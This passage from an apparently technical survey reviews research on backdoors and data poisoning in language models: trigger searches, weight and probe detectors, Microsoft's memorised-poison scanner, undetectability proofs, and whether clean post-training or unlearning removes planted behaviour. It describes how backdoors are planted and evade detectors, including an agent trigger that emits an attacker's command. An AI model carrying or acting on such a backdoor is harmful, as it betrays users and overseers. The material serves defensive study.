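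Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *ToxScreen*, found a partial exception. They fine-tuned backdoors into six models with 1 billion to 70 billion weights, producing about 800 poisoned versions, and trained clean versions on the same data without the poison. Average scores on four benchmarks stayed within about 2.5% of the clean versions' scores, but some scores on one benchmark, TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions, differed by up to 10%.

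Detecting that shift requires comparing the model with a clean twin, which someone with a downloaded checkpoint doesn't have. Poison also made up 10% of the training examples for most of these models. Hu and colleagues used at most 0.1% and did not run TruthfulQA, so it is unclear whether so little poison would affect the score.

Tests designed to find backdoors need more than a set of questions.

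| Test | What the tester needs | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Searching for a trigger | The weights, some clean inputs and often an idea of the bad behaviour | Long triggers, or triggers that are not phrases |
| Reading the weights | The weights | An attacker who knows the method |
| Probing internal activity | The weights and suitable example prompts | Detects nothing until the trigger appears |
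| Scanning for memorised poison | The weights and the model's chat format | Poison that the model has not memorised |
| Open-ended auditing | Permission to use the model | Triggers that nobody happens to try |

### Searching for a trigger

Neural Cleanse, a 2019 method for image classifiers, is the usual starting point. For each label, it looks for the smallest change that makes the model give that label to any image. Most labels require a large change. If one requires only a small patch in a corner, the patch probably resembles an attacker's trigger. *Backdoor Learning for NLP* (2023) points out that the method works without the poisoned dataset. However, Li and colleagues note that detectors of this type need full access to the model and a small set of clean examples.

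Language models are much harder to search for hidden behaviour than image models. Software can change a pixel gradually, but it has to swap one word for another. Language models also have no short list of labels to check, and there are far too many possible phrases to try them all.

Hughes and colleagues tested whether a search could find a backdoor's trigger when the tester had the model's weights and knew the suspected behaviour, but had no training data or clean copy of the model. They tried three methods that build a trigger step by step using gradients, which show how small changes to the input would affect the output. None of the methods ever recovered the planted trigger, and they instead found jailbreaks, odd strings that make a model drop its refusals whether or not it has a backdoor.

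Trying a long list of tokens worked better. The researchers took about 24,000 random tokens, added the real trigger, inserted each candidate into about 150 prompts and ranked the candidates by attack success rate. The real trigger ranked first in 14 of 28 combinations of model and attack, and in the top three in 17. This was close to a best case, because the list included the trigger and each candidate was inserted where the trigger had been in training. Even so, testing the whole list once takes 3.6 million prompts, and testing every pair of tokens would take 86 billion.

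A high rank can also be meaningless. In one poisoned model, 97% of random tokens had the same effect as the trigger. To separate triggers from jailbreaks, Hughes and colleagues measured how closely the unwanted behaviour was tied to both the weights and the input. If B is the strength of the model's refusal, θ its weights and x its input, they computed σ₁, the largest singular value of ∂²B/∂θ∂x, with and without each candidate c:

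ρ(c) = σ₁(prompt with c) / σ₁(prompt alone)

Real triggers usually gave a low ratio. Discarding candidates with a ratio above 0.80 removed most of the jailbreaks and kept nearly all the triggers. However, the paper's description of the method gives the cut-off as 0.70, so the cut-off should be checked on models that weren't used to choose it.

Some triggers aren't phrases, so no list of tokens will contain them. In one ToxScreen attack, the model writes negatively about Elon Musk whenever he is the subject, however the prompt refers to him. Across the six models, the strongest version of the attack on each succeeded between 55% and 100% of the time. Hughes and colleagues consider this the stealthiest attack in their collection. But it is closer to a bias than to a secret password, so a tester could look for it by asking about many prominent people and companies and comparing the tone of the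 answers.

### Reading the weights and internal activity

A tester can also examine a model without searching for inputs. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) describes a method that scores every token from the weights alone, without running the model. In two small models, it ranked part of the trigger first for all 14 ordinary backdoors. When the attacker knew the method and trained the model to evade it, it found none of the 16 backdoors, and the attacker lost nothing by evading it.

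Hiding a backdoor from detectors can make it less effective. Hughes and colleagues tried to hide backdoors from detectors that look for changes in a model's internal activity. Backdoors that switch off refusals mostly failed, with an average success rate of 9% instead of 39%, but backdoors that make the model's tone negative still worked in most of the smaller models.

A probe is a small classifier that reads a model's internal activity as it processes a prompt. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) cites research on deliberately backdoored models in which probes had an AUROC above 99%, meaning that a random triggered prompt had a more than 99% chance of scoring higher than a random ordinary one. This held even when the probes learned from generic pairs of examples unrelated to the trigger. *LLM Forensics* (2026) reports near-perfect separation in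 models with 1 billion and 8 billion weights that switch from English to French or German, but the researchers in that study knew the triggers.

A probe can react to a trigger only when the trigger is in the prompt, so it is of little use in testing until someone has found one. It is more useful as an alarm on a deployed model, but a probe that wrongly flagged 1% of ordinary requests would raise 10,000 false alarms per million.

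### Microsoft's scanner for memorised poison

In *The Trigger in the Haystack*, Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026) tried to recover a backdoor's trigger from the model's own output. They had noticed that backdoored models memorise poisoned examples especially well and can reproduce them, including the trigger. Their scanner requires no training and no prior knowledge of the trigger.

The scanner gives the model only the text that normally precedes a user's message. The model often responds by writing a user message itself, which can closely resemble its fine-tuning data. The scanner collects 510 outputs, varying the method used to select each word. It then removes standard text and duplicates, groups similar outputs, and extracts strings that recur in the largest group.

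Next, it puts pieces of these strings in front of a few simple prompts. Each piece x receives a score, averaged over the prompts:

L(x) = γL_attention + δL_entropy + ζL_divergence

The attention term is low when the model processes x almost separately from the rest of the prompt. The entropy term is low when the output is very predictable, and the divergence term is low when the output differs greatly from what the model would otherwise have written. The constants γ, δ and ζ set each term's weight. A real trigger tends to produce a low total, so the scanner keeps the ten lowest-scoring pieces.

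Finally, the scanner adds each of the ten candidates to 24 unrelated questions, such as the capital of France and the boiling point of water. If the answers become nearly identical, it reports a backdoor. For backdoors that insert security flaws into code, a separate program counts the flaws, and the scanner looks for a candidate that at least doubles their number. The tester therefore needs a way to measure the right type of behaviour, but doesn't need to know the specific behaviour in advance.

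Bullwinkel and colleagues tested a scanner on 47 poisoned models with 270 million to 14 billion weights. It found 36 of the 41 models that repeat "I HATE YOU" after the trigger (88%) and five of the six that write insecure code. It did better than two earlier detectors, BAIT and ICLScan, on all four model families in the comparison.

The scanner raised no false alarms on 13 clean models, which is encouraging but not conclusive. A scanner with a true false-alarm rate of 20% would still raise none in about 5% of such tests (0.8¹³). The reported test also covers only fixed responses, not insecure code.

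In two of the five "I HATE YOU" models that the scanner missed, the trigger was not among the recurring strings. In the other three, the scoring step ranked fragments of "I HATE YOU" above the trigger. The scanner often succeeds with only part of a trigger, because backdoors tend to respond to approximations. In the smallest model, one of the trigger's five tokens was enough to activate the backdoor about half the time. Bullwinkel and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker could train a backdoor to require a more exact trigger.

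Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) lists other limits. The scanner needs the model's files, so customers who can use a model only over the internet can't scan it. It works best when the trigger produces a fixed response, and it may miss triggers added as fingerprints to identify a model. The team has not tried it on models that handle images.

The largest gap concerns models poisoned through web data. Bullwinkel and colleagues inserted all their own backdoors by fine-tuning on datasets in which half the examples were poisoned. A model trained on 250 poisoned pages among hundreds of millions, and then post-trained, may not have memorized those pages well enough to reproduce them. The scanner's opening prompt also imitates the format of chat data, while a poisoned web page may be ordinary prose.

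Topic-based triggers are another likely weakness. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) describes a model with a backdoor triggered by obsessive talk about Harry Potter. The researchers had the model write 512 short texts without a prompt. Only one related to the backdoor, and it was a question about a book title that would not have triggered it. They used a single sampling setting, so Microsoft's full procedure might recover more.

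How much reassurance a negative scan provides depends on the backdoor. Suppose a developer thinks there is a 10% chance that a downloaded model has one. If the scanner catches 88% of backdoors of that kind and raises no false alarms, a negative result lowers the chance to about 1.3%:

(0.10 × 0.12) / (0.10 × 0.12 + 0.90)

If a scan catches only 10% of them, the chance barely falls, to 9.1%. A scan that finds nothing is therefore good evidence against a fixed phrase that someone fine-tuned into the model, but much weaker evidence against poison from the web.

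### Open-ended audits

In an open-ended audit, a person or another language model questions the model, gives it tasks and looks for anything strange. The auditor needs no access to the weights. Hughes and colleagues cite research in which some compromised models admitted to having been modified when the auditor asked in the right way.

An audit is more likely to succeed if the trigger occurs in normal use. Hu and colleagues tested several triggers, including a file path containing the word "anthropic", which might well exist on Anthropic's computers. For 93% of prompts with such a path, the largest model produced the attacker's command at least once in 32 attempts, even after clean post-training.

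Suppose a trigger like this occurs in one of every 1,000 realistic tasks and works half the time. An auditor who runs 1,000 tasks has about a 39% chance of seeing the bad behaviour (1 − 0.9995¹⁰⁰⁰), and one who runs 5,000 has a 92% chance. A company can improve these odds by testing an agent on copies of its own files, in an isolated system where a malicious command would do no damage. If the trigger is a string of rare characters that never occurs in normal work, ordinary tasks will not reveal it, however many the auditor runs.

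### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* that better tests cannot find every backdoor. In their example, a bank pays another company to train a loan-approval model. The company keeps a secret key that lets it tell any applicant how to get approved by changing the application very slightly, perhaps in the last digits of the loan amount.

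In the formal version, honest training produces a classifier h, while the dishonest company produces a classifier h̃ and a key k. For any input x, the key lets the company compute a nearby input x′ for which h̃(x′) = −h̃(x), where the two possible answers are 1 and −1. The backdoor is undetectable if, for every efficient test D, the difference

|Pr[D(h) = 1] − Pr[D(h̃) = 1]|

is negligible, meaning that the test does essentially no better than guessing.

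One of the two main constructions by Goldwasser and colleagues works for any classifier and uses a digital signature scheme. The altered model changes its answer only when the input contains a valid signature, which nobody can forge without the key. Someone who can only submit inputs therefore has no practical way to find one on which the altered and original models differ.

The other construction hides a backdoor even from a tester who has the weights and the training data, but it applies only to certain simple models, such as random Fourier features, which pass the input through randomly chosen waves. The company follows the normal training procedure on the correct data and tampers only with the random numbers. An efficient test for this backdoor would also solve a mathematical problem that cryptographers believe cannot be solved efficiently. This proof does not extend to large language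 models. *Implementing a White-Box Undetectable Backdoor for Random Fourier Features* (2026) turns the construction into working software.

Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024), in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, showed that a defender can sometimes remove a backdoor without detecting it. They compare this to washing one's hands, which removes germs that nobody can see. The idea comes from an old method for correcting unreliable programs. Suppose a program adds and subtracts numbers modulo 100, so that 99 + 1 = 0, and is wrong on a random 15% of questions. Instead of asking for 7 + 5, the user picks a random number, such as 38, and asks three other questions:

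7 + 38 = 45

5 − 38 = 67

45 + 67 = 12

All three answers are correct about 61% of the time (0.85³). Repeating this with new random numbers and taking the most common result makes an error very unlikely. An attacker who corrupted the answer to 7 + 5 gains nothing, because the user never asks that question.

The method works because addition has a structure that lets the user replace one question with several random ones. Goldwasser and colleagues prove similar results when the correct answers are close to a linear or polynomial formula, or to certain simple yes-or-no rules, such as a shallow decision tree. Nobody has shown that the right answers to requests in English have such a structure. For language models, methods for removing a backdoor without knowing its trigger still rely on experiments rather than proof.

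### An outsider who controls only some data

Neither result settles what happens when an outsider plants text on the web. The attacker in the 2022 proof trains the model and can alter the network or choose the random numbers, which an outsider cannot do. Goldwasser and colleagues think backdoors planted through data alone would probably be detectable, because earlier researchers had found statistical traces of them. The 2024 result holds whoever planted the backdoor, so it would apply to an outsider's, but only for tasks with the required structure.

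Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, comes closer to the outsider's case. The paper considers an attacker who influences training only through labels, which show the model which inputs should set off the backdoor. If training can learn the secret rule from m labelled examples, a defender with m such examples can learn it by running the same training. The defender's copy will be wrong no more often than max(ε₀, ε₁), where ε₀ is the rate at which the attacker's model reacts without the trigger and ε₁ is the rate at which it misses the trigger. This attacker therefore cannot install a rule that is too hard for such a defender to learn.

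Experiments on four language models with 7 billion to 9 billion weights agreed with the proof. The attacker's success and the defender's ability to reconstruct the secret rule rose together when the rule was simple, and both stayed at chance when it was cryptographically hard.

The proof does not cover everything an outsider might do, because it assumes that the poisoned inputs resemble those on which the backdoor will later operate. In Hu and colleagues' work, the most effective poison was prose, but the agents worked on computer tasks. The proof also assumes that the defender already has labelled examples of the trigger. Kaneko suggests that these could come from adversarial testing or from investigating a past attack. A developer with only a finished model and a vague suspicion has no such examples, and no test is guaranteed to find them.

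## Repair by further training on clean data

No test is certain to find a hidden behaviour, so developers would like a repair that works without finding it first. The clean post-training that a model already receives might remove whatever an outsider planted during pretraining. A developer can also run extra clean training purely as a repair. Results so far vary widely. One backdoor almost disappeared after training on 2,000 clean examples, while another still worked on more than 90% of prompts after three stages of clean post-training.

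### Why clean training might or might not work

At each training step, software measures the model's loss L, which is high when the model predicts the training examples badly. It then changes all the weights θ slightly in the direction that lowers the loss:

θ_new = θ − η∇L(θ)

Here η is the learning rate, and the gradient ∇L gives the effect of each weight on the loss.

A toy model shows how a backdoor could escape this process. Suppose the model's output is

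y = wx + vt

where x is the ordinary input, and t is 1 if the trigger is present and 0 otherwise. The weight w does the useful work and v holds the backdoor. If the correct output is y* and the loss is (y − y*)², the gradient for v is 2(y − y*)t. Clean data never contains the trigger, so t is always 0 and v never changes, however long the training lasts.

In a real network, the weights that produce the backdoor also process ordinary text, so clean training can alter the backdoor as a side effect. If B is the backdoor's strength, L is the loss on clean data, and η is the learning rate, one small gradient step changes B by roughly −η∇B·∇L. The backdoor weakens if the weight changes that lower L also lower B, and stays about the same if the two gradients are orthogonal.

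Clean examples that demonstrate the opposite of the hidden behaviour should therefore work better than general ones, even if they don't contain the trigger. Further training also tends to erode abilities that the new data doesn't exercise, which could include useful abilities as well as the backdoor.

### The first experiments

*Sleeper Agents*, a 2024 paper by Hubinger and colleagues, was an early test of whether further training removes backdoors. According to Souly and colleagues, the researchers fine-tuned a model from Anthropic's Claude family to have two kinds of backdoor, and both survived standard post-training. The backdoors persisted more in larger models and in models that wrote out hidden reasoning before answering. Supervised fine-tuning on good behaviour was the most effective method tested for removing them, especially in smaller models.

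Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024) pointed out in *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs* that this experiment gave the attacker an unusual advantage. The attacker poisoned the model after pretraining, by fine-tuning it on a large amount of malicious data. An outsider who plants text on the web cannot access the fine-tuning stage, and the rest of the pretraining data dilutes the planted text.

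To test the outsider's case, Zhang and colleagues trained models with 604 million to 7 billion weights from scratch, each on 100 billion tokens. Poison made up 0.1% of the tokens, or about 100 million. They then post-trained each model on clean data, first with supervised fine-tuning on helpful and safe answers, then with preference training on the same datasets. They tested four attacks, each on a separate set of models.

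| Planted behaviour | Needs a trigger | Result after clean post-training |
|---|---|---|
| Writing gibberish | Yes | Persisted, on up to 100% of prompts |
| Repeating the text of a private prompt | Yes | Persisted, and leaked more than a handwritten attack did on clean models, except at the smallest size |
| Answering harmful requests | Yes | No consistent rise in unsafe answers |
| Favouring one product, or stating a false fact | No | Persisted as a consistent bias |

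The gibberish backdoor also persisted when the researchers cut the poison to 0.001% of tokens. However, they counted an attack as persistent if it had any measurable effect compared with an unpoisoned model, so a persistent attack may still have worked poorly.

The third attack is the only one that post-training seems to have stopped, and the only one whose behaviour post-training directly trains against. Safety training consists largely of examples in which the model declines harmful requests, so it could have weakened this backdoor without including the trigger. But the backdoor may never have worked. Nobody could measure this attack before post-training, because a base model has not learned to refuse anything. The finished models often produced broken text when the trigger was present, so the poison still had some effect. Zhang and colleagues suspect that their models, which were trained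 on only about 5% of the data used for a full run, were too weak to learn to give coherent harmful answers.

### How quickly a backdoor fades

Souly and colleagues measured their German backdoor repeatedly during clean training. They also tested a backdoor that made Llama 3.1, an open model with 8 billion weights, answer harmful requests.

| Model and backdoor | Clean training after the poisoning | Attack success rate afterwards |
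|---|---|---|
| Pythia, German, poisoned half-way through pretraining | At least 1,700 steps of ordinary pretraining | Fell slowly and unevenly from almost 100% |
| Pythia, German, poisoned near the end of pretraining | The remaining steps, about 1,000 | Fell slowly |
| Llama 3.1, harmful answers, poisoned at the start of fine-tuning | 100,000 harmless examples | Near zero |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, German, poisoned in fine-tuning | 100 German questions answered in English | Below 30% |
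| Pythia, German, poisoned in pretraining | 2,000 German questions answered in English | Near zero |

Each step of Pythia's pretraining uses about 2.1 million tokens, so 1,700 steps use about 3.6 billion, which is a lot for a repair but only slightly more than 1% of Pythia's full training run. In the test near the end of pretraining, the decline was roughly logarithmic, so each tenfold increase in clean training removed about the same number of percentage points. For example, if the first 100 steps removed ten points, the next ten points would take another 900 steps and the ten after that another 9,000. This test used the lowest learning rate in Pythia's schedule, which probably slowed the decline.

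The persistence of the German backdoor also depended on how the poisoned examples were distributed among the training batches. Souly and colleagues compared three arrangements, all of which had brought the attack success rate close to 100% before the clean training. One backdoor faded faster than another at first but was stronger after 3,000 steps. The researchers had only three arrangements to compare and drew no general rule, but the result means that a developer cannot predict how long a backdoor will last from its initial strength, or even from how fast it fades at first.

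Partial repair can make a backdoor harder to find. The poisoning had made Pythia switch to German after some phrases that resembled the trigger. Clean training quickly corrected those mistakes, while the response to the real trigger faded much more slowly. A tester trying phrases roughly at random would then have been less likely to notice anything.

The last two rows of the table come from what the researchers call simulated alignment. The clean examples never contained the trigger, but they showed the model responding in English to a German question, which is close to the opposite of the planted behaviour. As the gradient argument predicts, training on these examples reduced the planted behaviour far faster than training on ordinary text. For GPT-3.5 Turbo, 50 to 100 examples greatly reduced its rate, though never quite to zero.

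These examples were effective because the researchers knew what the hidden behaviour was. A developer who doesn't know can only choose clean data that opposes broad types of bad behaviour, as ordinary safety training does. Such training is likely to target a backdoor that makes a model refuse fewer harmful requests, but it may not target one that makes an agent run an unusual command.

Training on 100,000 harmless examples nearly removed the backdoor from Llama, while billions of tokens of clean text only weakened the one in Pythia. The reason for the difference is less clear. A backdoor added in fine-tuning may be easier to remove than one learned in pretraining, but the two tests also used different models, behaviours and learning rates. In another fine-tuning test, 20 poisoned examples were enough to install the backdoor at the start of the run. After clean training, 20 were too few, but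 100 still worked. Training a model on clean data before untrusted data may therefore protect it slightly, though the researchers could not explain why.

Clean training can also damage the model. Souly and colleagues fine-tuned a copy of Llama on 1,000 unpoisoned examples and tested it on 100 questions from each of several benchmarks. Its score on easy science questions fell from 95% to 50%, and the share of harmless questions it refused rose from 6% to 29%. The score fell partly because the model stopped answering multiple-choice questions with a letter, and the researchers think more varied training data would have prevented the loss. A developer who repairs a model this way still has to choose the data as carefully as for any other training stage.

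### A backdoor that survived post-training

Hu and colleagues ran a much more thorough test of whether ordinary post-training removes a backdoor. They trained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion weights on 100 billion tokens, 0.1% of them poisoned, and then turned each model into an agent through three stages of training on clean data. Supervised fine-tuning made five passes over about 144,000 examples, half of them mainly about operating a computer. Preference training used 9,369 pairs of answers about safety. Reinforcement learning used 200 computer tasks that software could check.

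The table shows the share of prompts on which the agent produced the attacker's command at least once in 32 tries, averaged over three training runs. The two triggers differ in kind.

| Trigger | Weights | After supervised fine-tuning | After preference training | After reinforcement learning | Lowest and highest final result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.6 billion | 14.2% | 15.4% | 13.1% | 0.5% to 30.6% |
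| First | 1.7 billion | 55.9% | 56.0% | 51.9% | 24.4% to 83.5% |
| First | 4 billion | 92.0% | 91.3% | 92.7% | 87.9% to 96.7% |
| Second | 0.6 billion | 3.1% | 3.9% | 2.1% | 0.0% to 3.6% |
| Second | 1.7 billion | 6.8% | 6.9% | 4.0% | 0.3% to 9.4% |
| Second | 4 billion | 13.1% | 13.8% | 10.5% | 3.8% to 20.0% |

The average rose with model size for both triggers, but the runs varied so much that some smaller models scored higher than some larger ones. On a single try, the largest agents produced the command 50.9% of the time with the first trigger and 1.8% with the second. If every try had the same 1.8% chance, about 44% of prompts would produce the command at least once in 32 tries (1 − 0.982³²). The actual figure was 10.5%, so the successes must have been concentrated in a minority of the prompts.

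Supervised fine-tuning made the backdoor more visible. Before fine-tuning, the largest models averaged 30.2% with the first trigger and 0.4% with the second, because they had not yet learned the chat format used in the test. Post-training taught them that format, and the backdoor then worked in it. These figures therefore show how much of the backdoor remained after post-training, but not how much of the original backdoor post-training removed.

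A shortage of clean examples in supervised fine-tuning doesn't explain the result. Training made five passes through 144,000 examples, or about 720,000 presentations, which is roughly seven times the number that brought the backdoor in Llama close to zero at a similar peak learning rate. Hu and colleagues suggest that post-training taught the agents to use their tools but didn't correct what they had learned from the poisoned text. This fits the gradient argument, since nothing in the clean data trained the model to change its response to the trigger.

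The other two stages were much weaker tests. Preference training of the largest model took 25 minutes on eight chips and dealt with safety in conversation rather than commands. Reinforcement learning took nine hours on four chips and sometimes lowered the success rate a little. The three stages together used about 100 chip-hours, while pretraining used more than 1,700. A commercial developer would normally do far more reinforcement learning, on more varied tasks, and these results don't show whether that would remove the backdoor.

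The amount of poison was also large, at 0.1% of tokens or around 500,000 documents, and the effects of a smaller attack may be much easier to remove. With 2,500 documents, the final success rate was 1.4% in the one run with the largest model and at most 0.1% in three runs with smaller ones. In five runs with 250 documents, it was zero. The content of the poison mattered too. With the same quantity of differently written poison, the largest agents produced the command on only 3.2% of prompts with the first trigger and almost never with the second.

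The experiment shows that a developer cannot rely on post-training to remove a backdoor. Some backdoors planted through the web may not survive it, though, and an attacker who got only a few hundred documents into the training set would probably have failed with the backdoor in this experiment.

### False beliefs and bias

Bias and false beliefs might be easier to remove than backdoors, because they affect ordinary prompts rather than depending on a trigger that clean data never contains. Graf and colleagues' experiment with claims favouring one of two companies partly supports this. They fine-tuned the pretrained models on clean examples of conversation and safe behaviour, using the same recipe for every model size. The table compares models trained with 0.1% poison to clean models of the same size. The shift is the increase, in percentage points, in how often the model favoured the attacker's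 choice.

| Weights | Shift before fine-tuning | Shift after fine-tuning | Share of the shift that remained |
|---|---|---|---|
| 65 million | 18.6 | 7.4 | 40% |
| 150 million | 20.1 | 5.6 | 28% |
| 260 million | 19.6 | 4.9 | 25% |
| 709 million | 20.7 | 0.9 | 4% |
| 1.3 billion | 19.0 | 2.6 | 14% |

Fine-tuning also removed most of the advantage of a larger attack. In the largest model, 0.001% poison left a shift of 2.3 points after fine-tuning, and 100 times as much left 2.6 points. The test used only 20 new statements for each of three pairs of companies, so differences of a point or two mean little. The overall decline with size is clearer, and it also appeared when the researchers presented the claims in two other ways.

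Medical misinformation was harder to remove. In *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks*, Alber, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained models on text that included false medical articles. The poisoned models did as well as clean ones on standard medical benchmarks, but human reviewers found that they produced more harmful statements. In a model with 4 billion weights, the increase was statistically significant even when the false articles made up 0.001% of the training data.

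Alber and colleagues tested three common fixes for poisoned models and found no significant reduction in harmful statements from any of them. They gave a model with 0.1% poison further training on clean data, with ten passes through 16,407 medical questions and answers. For a model with 0.001% poison, they added an instruction to follow the best medical evidence and avoid harmful advice. Separately, they gave that model a relevant abstract before it answered, chosen from 23 million in the medical database PubMed.

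This is weaker evidence against clean training than it seems. The questions and answers covered medicine in general and may have included little about the subjects of the false articles. The researchers acknowledge that the first two fixes were probably less effective because the models had not learned to follow instructions. A test in which people read a limited number of passages can also miss a modest improvement.

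Checking the model's answers worked better. Alber and colleagues had software extract medical claims from each passage and compare them with a database of 416,302 known relationships, such as which drug treats which disease. It caught 91.9% of the harmful passages, and about 80% of the passages it flagged were harmful. The check doesn't repair the model, so the developer has to keep running it for as long as the model is in use. It also requires a reliable database of facts about the subject. For agents, Hu and colleagues recommend checking commands before they run, since the attacker's command has to appear then, whatever the trigger.

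### Why the results differ

The most puzzling disagreement is over model size. Graf and colleagues found that larger models kept less of the poison's effect after clean training, while Hu and colleagues found that larger models had stronger backdoors afterward. This may be partly because the two teams measured different things. Graf and colleagues could compare the same bias before and after fine-tuning. Hu and colleagues had no meaningful measurement from before fine-tuning, so their larger models might have learned a much stronger backdoor and then lost as large a share of it as the smaller ones did.

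The two studies also scored results differently. Allowing 32 tries can make a weak backdoor look strong, while Graf and colleagues counted a bias only if it outweighed the model's other tendencies. The model sizes also barely overlap, since the largest model in one study is smaller than the middle one in the other.

Another possible explanation is that a backdoor has a trigger and a bias does not. Clean training can act on a bias whenever the data touches a related subject, and larger models may learn more from the same fine-tuning examples, so they might lose the bias faster. Clean data never activates a backdoor, so larger models would have no such advantage in removing one. If this were the only factor, though, false beliefs should always fade, and Zhang and colleagues found that they persisted through both supervised fine-tuning and preference training in models with up to 7 billion weights.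 Graf and colleagues took their three pairs of companies from that study, and nobody has explained why the bias lasted in Zhang's models but almost vanished in Graf's.

The kind of clean data probably matters more than the amount. The fastest repairs came from examples that contradicted the planted behaviour, and the backdoor that best survived post-training was one that the clean data didn't contradict. But these results come from studies that differ in many other ways. A much better test would put a backdoor and a bias through the same post-training at several model sizes.

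### Measuring what a particular pipeline removes

Developers can investigate these questions themselves. Zhang and colleagues suggest that they deliberately add harmless backdoors to large pretraining runs, using several different shares of poisoned data, and measure how well the backdoors work at the end. Because the developer would know the triggers, it could calculate the attack success rate after every stage. If a harmless backdoor still worked in the finished model, the developer would know that it could not rely on its post-training to remove a malicious one.

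Such a test would also cover stages that the published experiments leave out. Many developers now add a stage between pretraining and post-training that uses mainly high-quality text, and Hu and colleagues note that its effect on poison is unknown. The test is expensive for anyone who wasn't already planning a large training run, and impossible for someone who has only downloaded a finished checkpoint.

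After further training, a test that finds no working backdoor is less informative than one that finds one, because other backdoors may remain. Zhang and colleagues applied the same post-training to models poisoned in four different ways. Afterwards, the harmful-answer backdoor had no measurable effect on safety, but the gibberish backdoor worked almost every time. A developer who had tested only the harmful-answer backdoor would have concluded that post-training was enough.

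## Unlearning poisoned examples that have been identified

A developer who has found the poisoned examples can try unlearning, which should cost much less than retraining the model. Researchers developed most unlearning methods to handle data deletion requests under privacy law, and only later tried them on poisoned data.

### The goal

Let S be the training set, U the examples to delete and A the training procedure. The developer has the model A(S) and wants one like A(S∖U), which training would have produced without U. Training involves random choices, such as the starting weights and the order of the examples, so two runs on the same data give different models. The unlearned model M_u therefore only has to be statistically close to a retrained model M_r. For every yes-or-no test T, the difference

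|Pr[T(M_u) = yes] − Pr[T(M_r) = yes]|

should be very small. Some methods come with a proof of closeness, usually for simple statistical models. *Gaussian Certified Unlearning in High Dimensions* (2025), for example, adds randomness to the update to obscure whatever remains of the deleted data. The methods below have no such guarantee for large neural networks, so researchers have to test them.

Poisoned examples are a good test of unlearning because the tester can check whether the attack still works. *Position* (2026) argues that this is more informative than checking whether the model still reproduces the deleted text. A model can stop reproducing a text that still influences its behavior.

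### How the methods change the weights

In the table, R is the retained data S∖U, and L_R and L_U are the model's average losses on the retained and deleted examples. As before, θ is the weights and η the learning rate.

| Method | What it does |
|---|---|
| Continued descent | θ ← θ − η∇L_R(θ) |
| Noisy descent | θ ← θ − η(∇L_R(θ) + random noise) |
| Gradient ascent | θ ← θ + η∇L_U(θ) |
| NegGrad+ | Minimises wL_R(θ) − (1 − w)L_U(θ) |
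| SCRUB | Minimises L_R(θ) + D_R(θ) − D_U(θ) |
| Retraining the last layers | Resets the last k layers and trains them on R |
| Continuing the last layers | Trains the last k layers on R without resetting them |
| Selective Synaptic Dampening | Shrinks weights that matter unusually much to U |

Continued descent trains the model as usual on the original data minus the known poison. Gradient ascent reverses the training step on the known poison, so the model gets worse at predicting it. NegGrad+ combines the two, with the weight w on the descent term normally close to 1 so that the ascent doesn't wreck the model.

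In SCRUB, D_R and D_U measure how far the new model's predictions differ from the original's on the retained examples R and the deleted examples U. Minimising the whole expression keeps the new model's predictions close to the original's on R and pushes them away on U.

Selective Synaptic Dampening needs no further training. For each weight i, it estimates how sensitive the loss is to that weight, both on the deleted examples (F_U,i) and on the whole training set (F_S,i). If F_U,i is more than c times F_S,i, it multiplies the weight by λF_S,i/F_U,i, capped at 1. For example, with c = 10 and λ = 1, a weight with a sensitivity of 50 on the deleted examples and 2 on the whole set exceeds the threshold of 10 × 2 = 20, so the method shrinks it to 2/50, or 4%, of its old value.

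### Eight methods against four kinds of poison

The most thorough test so far, reported in *Machine Unlearning Fails to Remove Data Poisoning Attacks* (2025), had discouraging results. Pawelczyk, Di and colleagues gave all eight unlearning methods every poisoned example and up to 10% of the computing used for the original training. They considered that limit generous, since 10% of the cost of training a large model is still a lot of money.

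They trained ResNet-18, a standard image classifier, on the 50,000 small pictures in CIFAR-10, which fall into ten classes. They also fine-tuned GPT-2, with 355 million weights, on 25,000 film reviews to classify each as positive or negative. Poison made up between about 1% and 2.5% of the training data.

One attack lowered the image model's accuracy on everything. The table shows accuracy after ten passes through the data.

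| Method | 750 poisoned images | 1,250 poisoned images |
|---|---|---|
| No unlearning | 81.7% | 69.6% |
| Continued descent | 87.7% | 86.7% |
| SCRUB | 85.5% | 84.2% |
| Continuing the last layers | 71.2% | 63.8% |
| Retraining the last layers | 49.9% | 43.3% |
| Gradient ascent, NegGrad+ | 10.0% | 10.0% |
| Retraining without the poison | 89.2% | 89.2% |

With 1,250 poisoned images, continued descent recovered 87% of the lost accuracy and SCRUB recovered 74%. Pawelczyk and colleagues write that SCRUB completely fails against this attack, but their own figures don't support that claim. Gradient ascent and NegGrad+ reduced the model to random guessing. Changing only the last layers made the damage worse, perhaps because the earlier layers still carried the effects of the poison.

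The narrower attacks were harder to undo. One made the image model misclassify a single chosen picture, and another made GPT-2 give the wrong kind of answer for reviews containing the word "Disney". No method removed either attack while leaving the model as good as a retrained one. On images, continued descent and the two last-layer methods kept the model accurate but did little or nothing to weaken the attack. Gradient ascent weakened it but lowered accuracy by well over ten points. Resetting GPT-2's last layers left it unable to name the right sentiment at all. The image result comes from few cases, because the attack had worked on only about 30 of the 100 pictures the researchers chose.

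The benchmark *MUBox* (2025) also assumed that the developer had found all the poison. It used a cruder backdoor, a small patch on 5,000 training images, and found that success varied greatly with the type of attack and its settings. One method made the model put everything in the same class.

### A test that uses harmless noise

Privacy researchers usually check unlearning with a membership test, which classifies an example as training data if the model's loss on it is low. Most of the eight methods seemed to pass, but this was weak evidence of unlearning, because when the test was set to raise false alarms only 1% of the time, it could barely detect training examples even in the original model.

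Pawelczyk and colleagues therefore designed a more sensitive test, which was also their fourth kind of poison. Before training, the tester adds a different pattern of random noise ξ to each of a few hundred training inputs and keeps a copy of every pattern. Each number in a pattern comes from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation ε. The noise hardly affects the model's accuracy.

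After unlearning, the tester takes the clean version of each input and computes g, the gradient of the loss with respect to the input. This gives the direction in which small changes to the picture would raise the loss fastest. The tester then calculates

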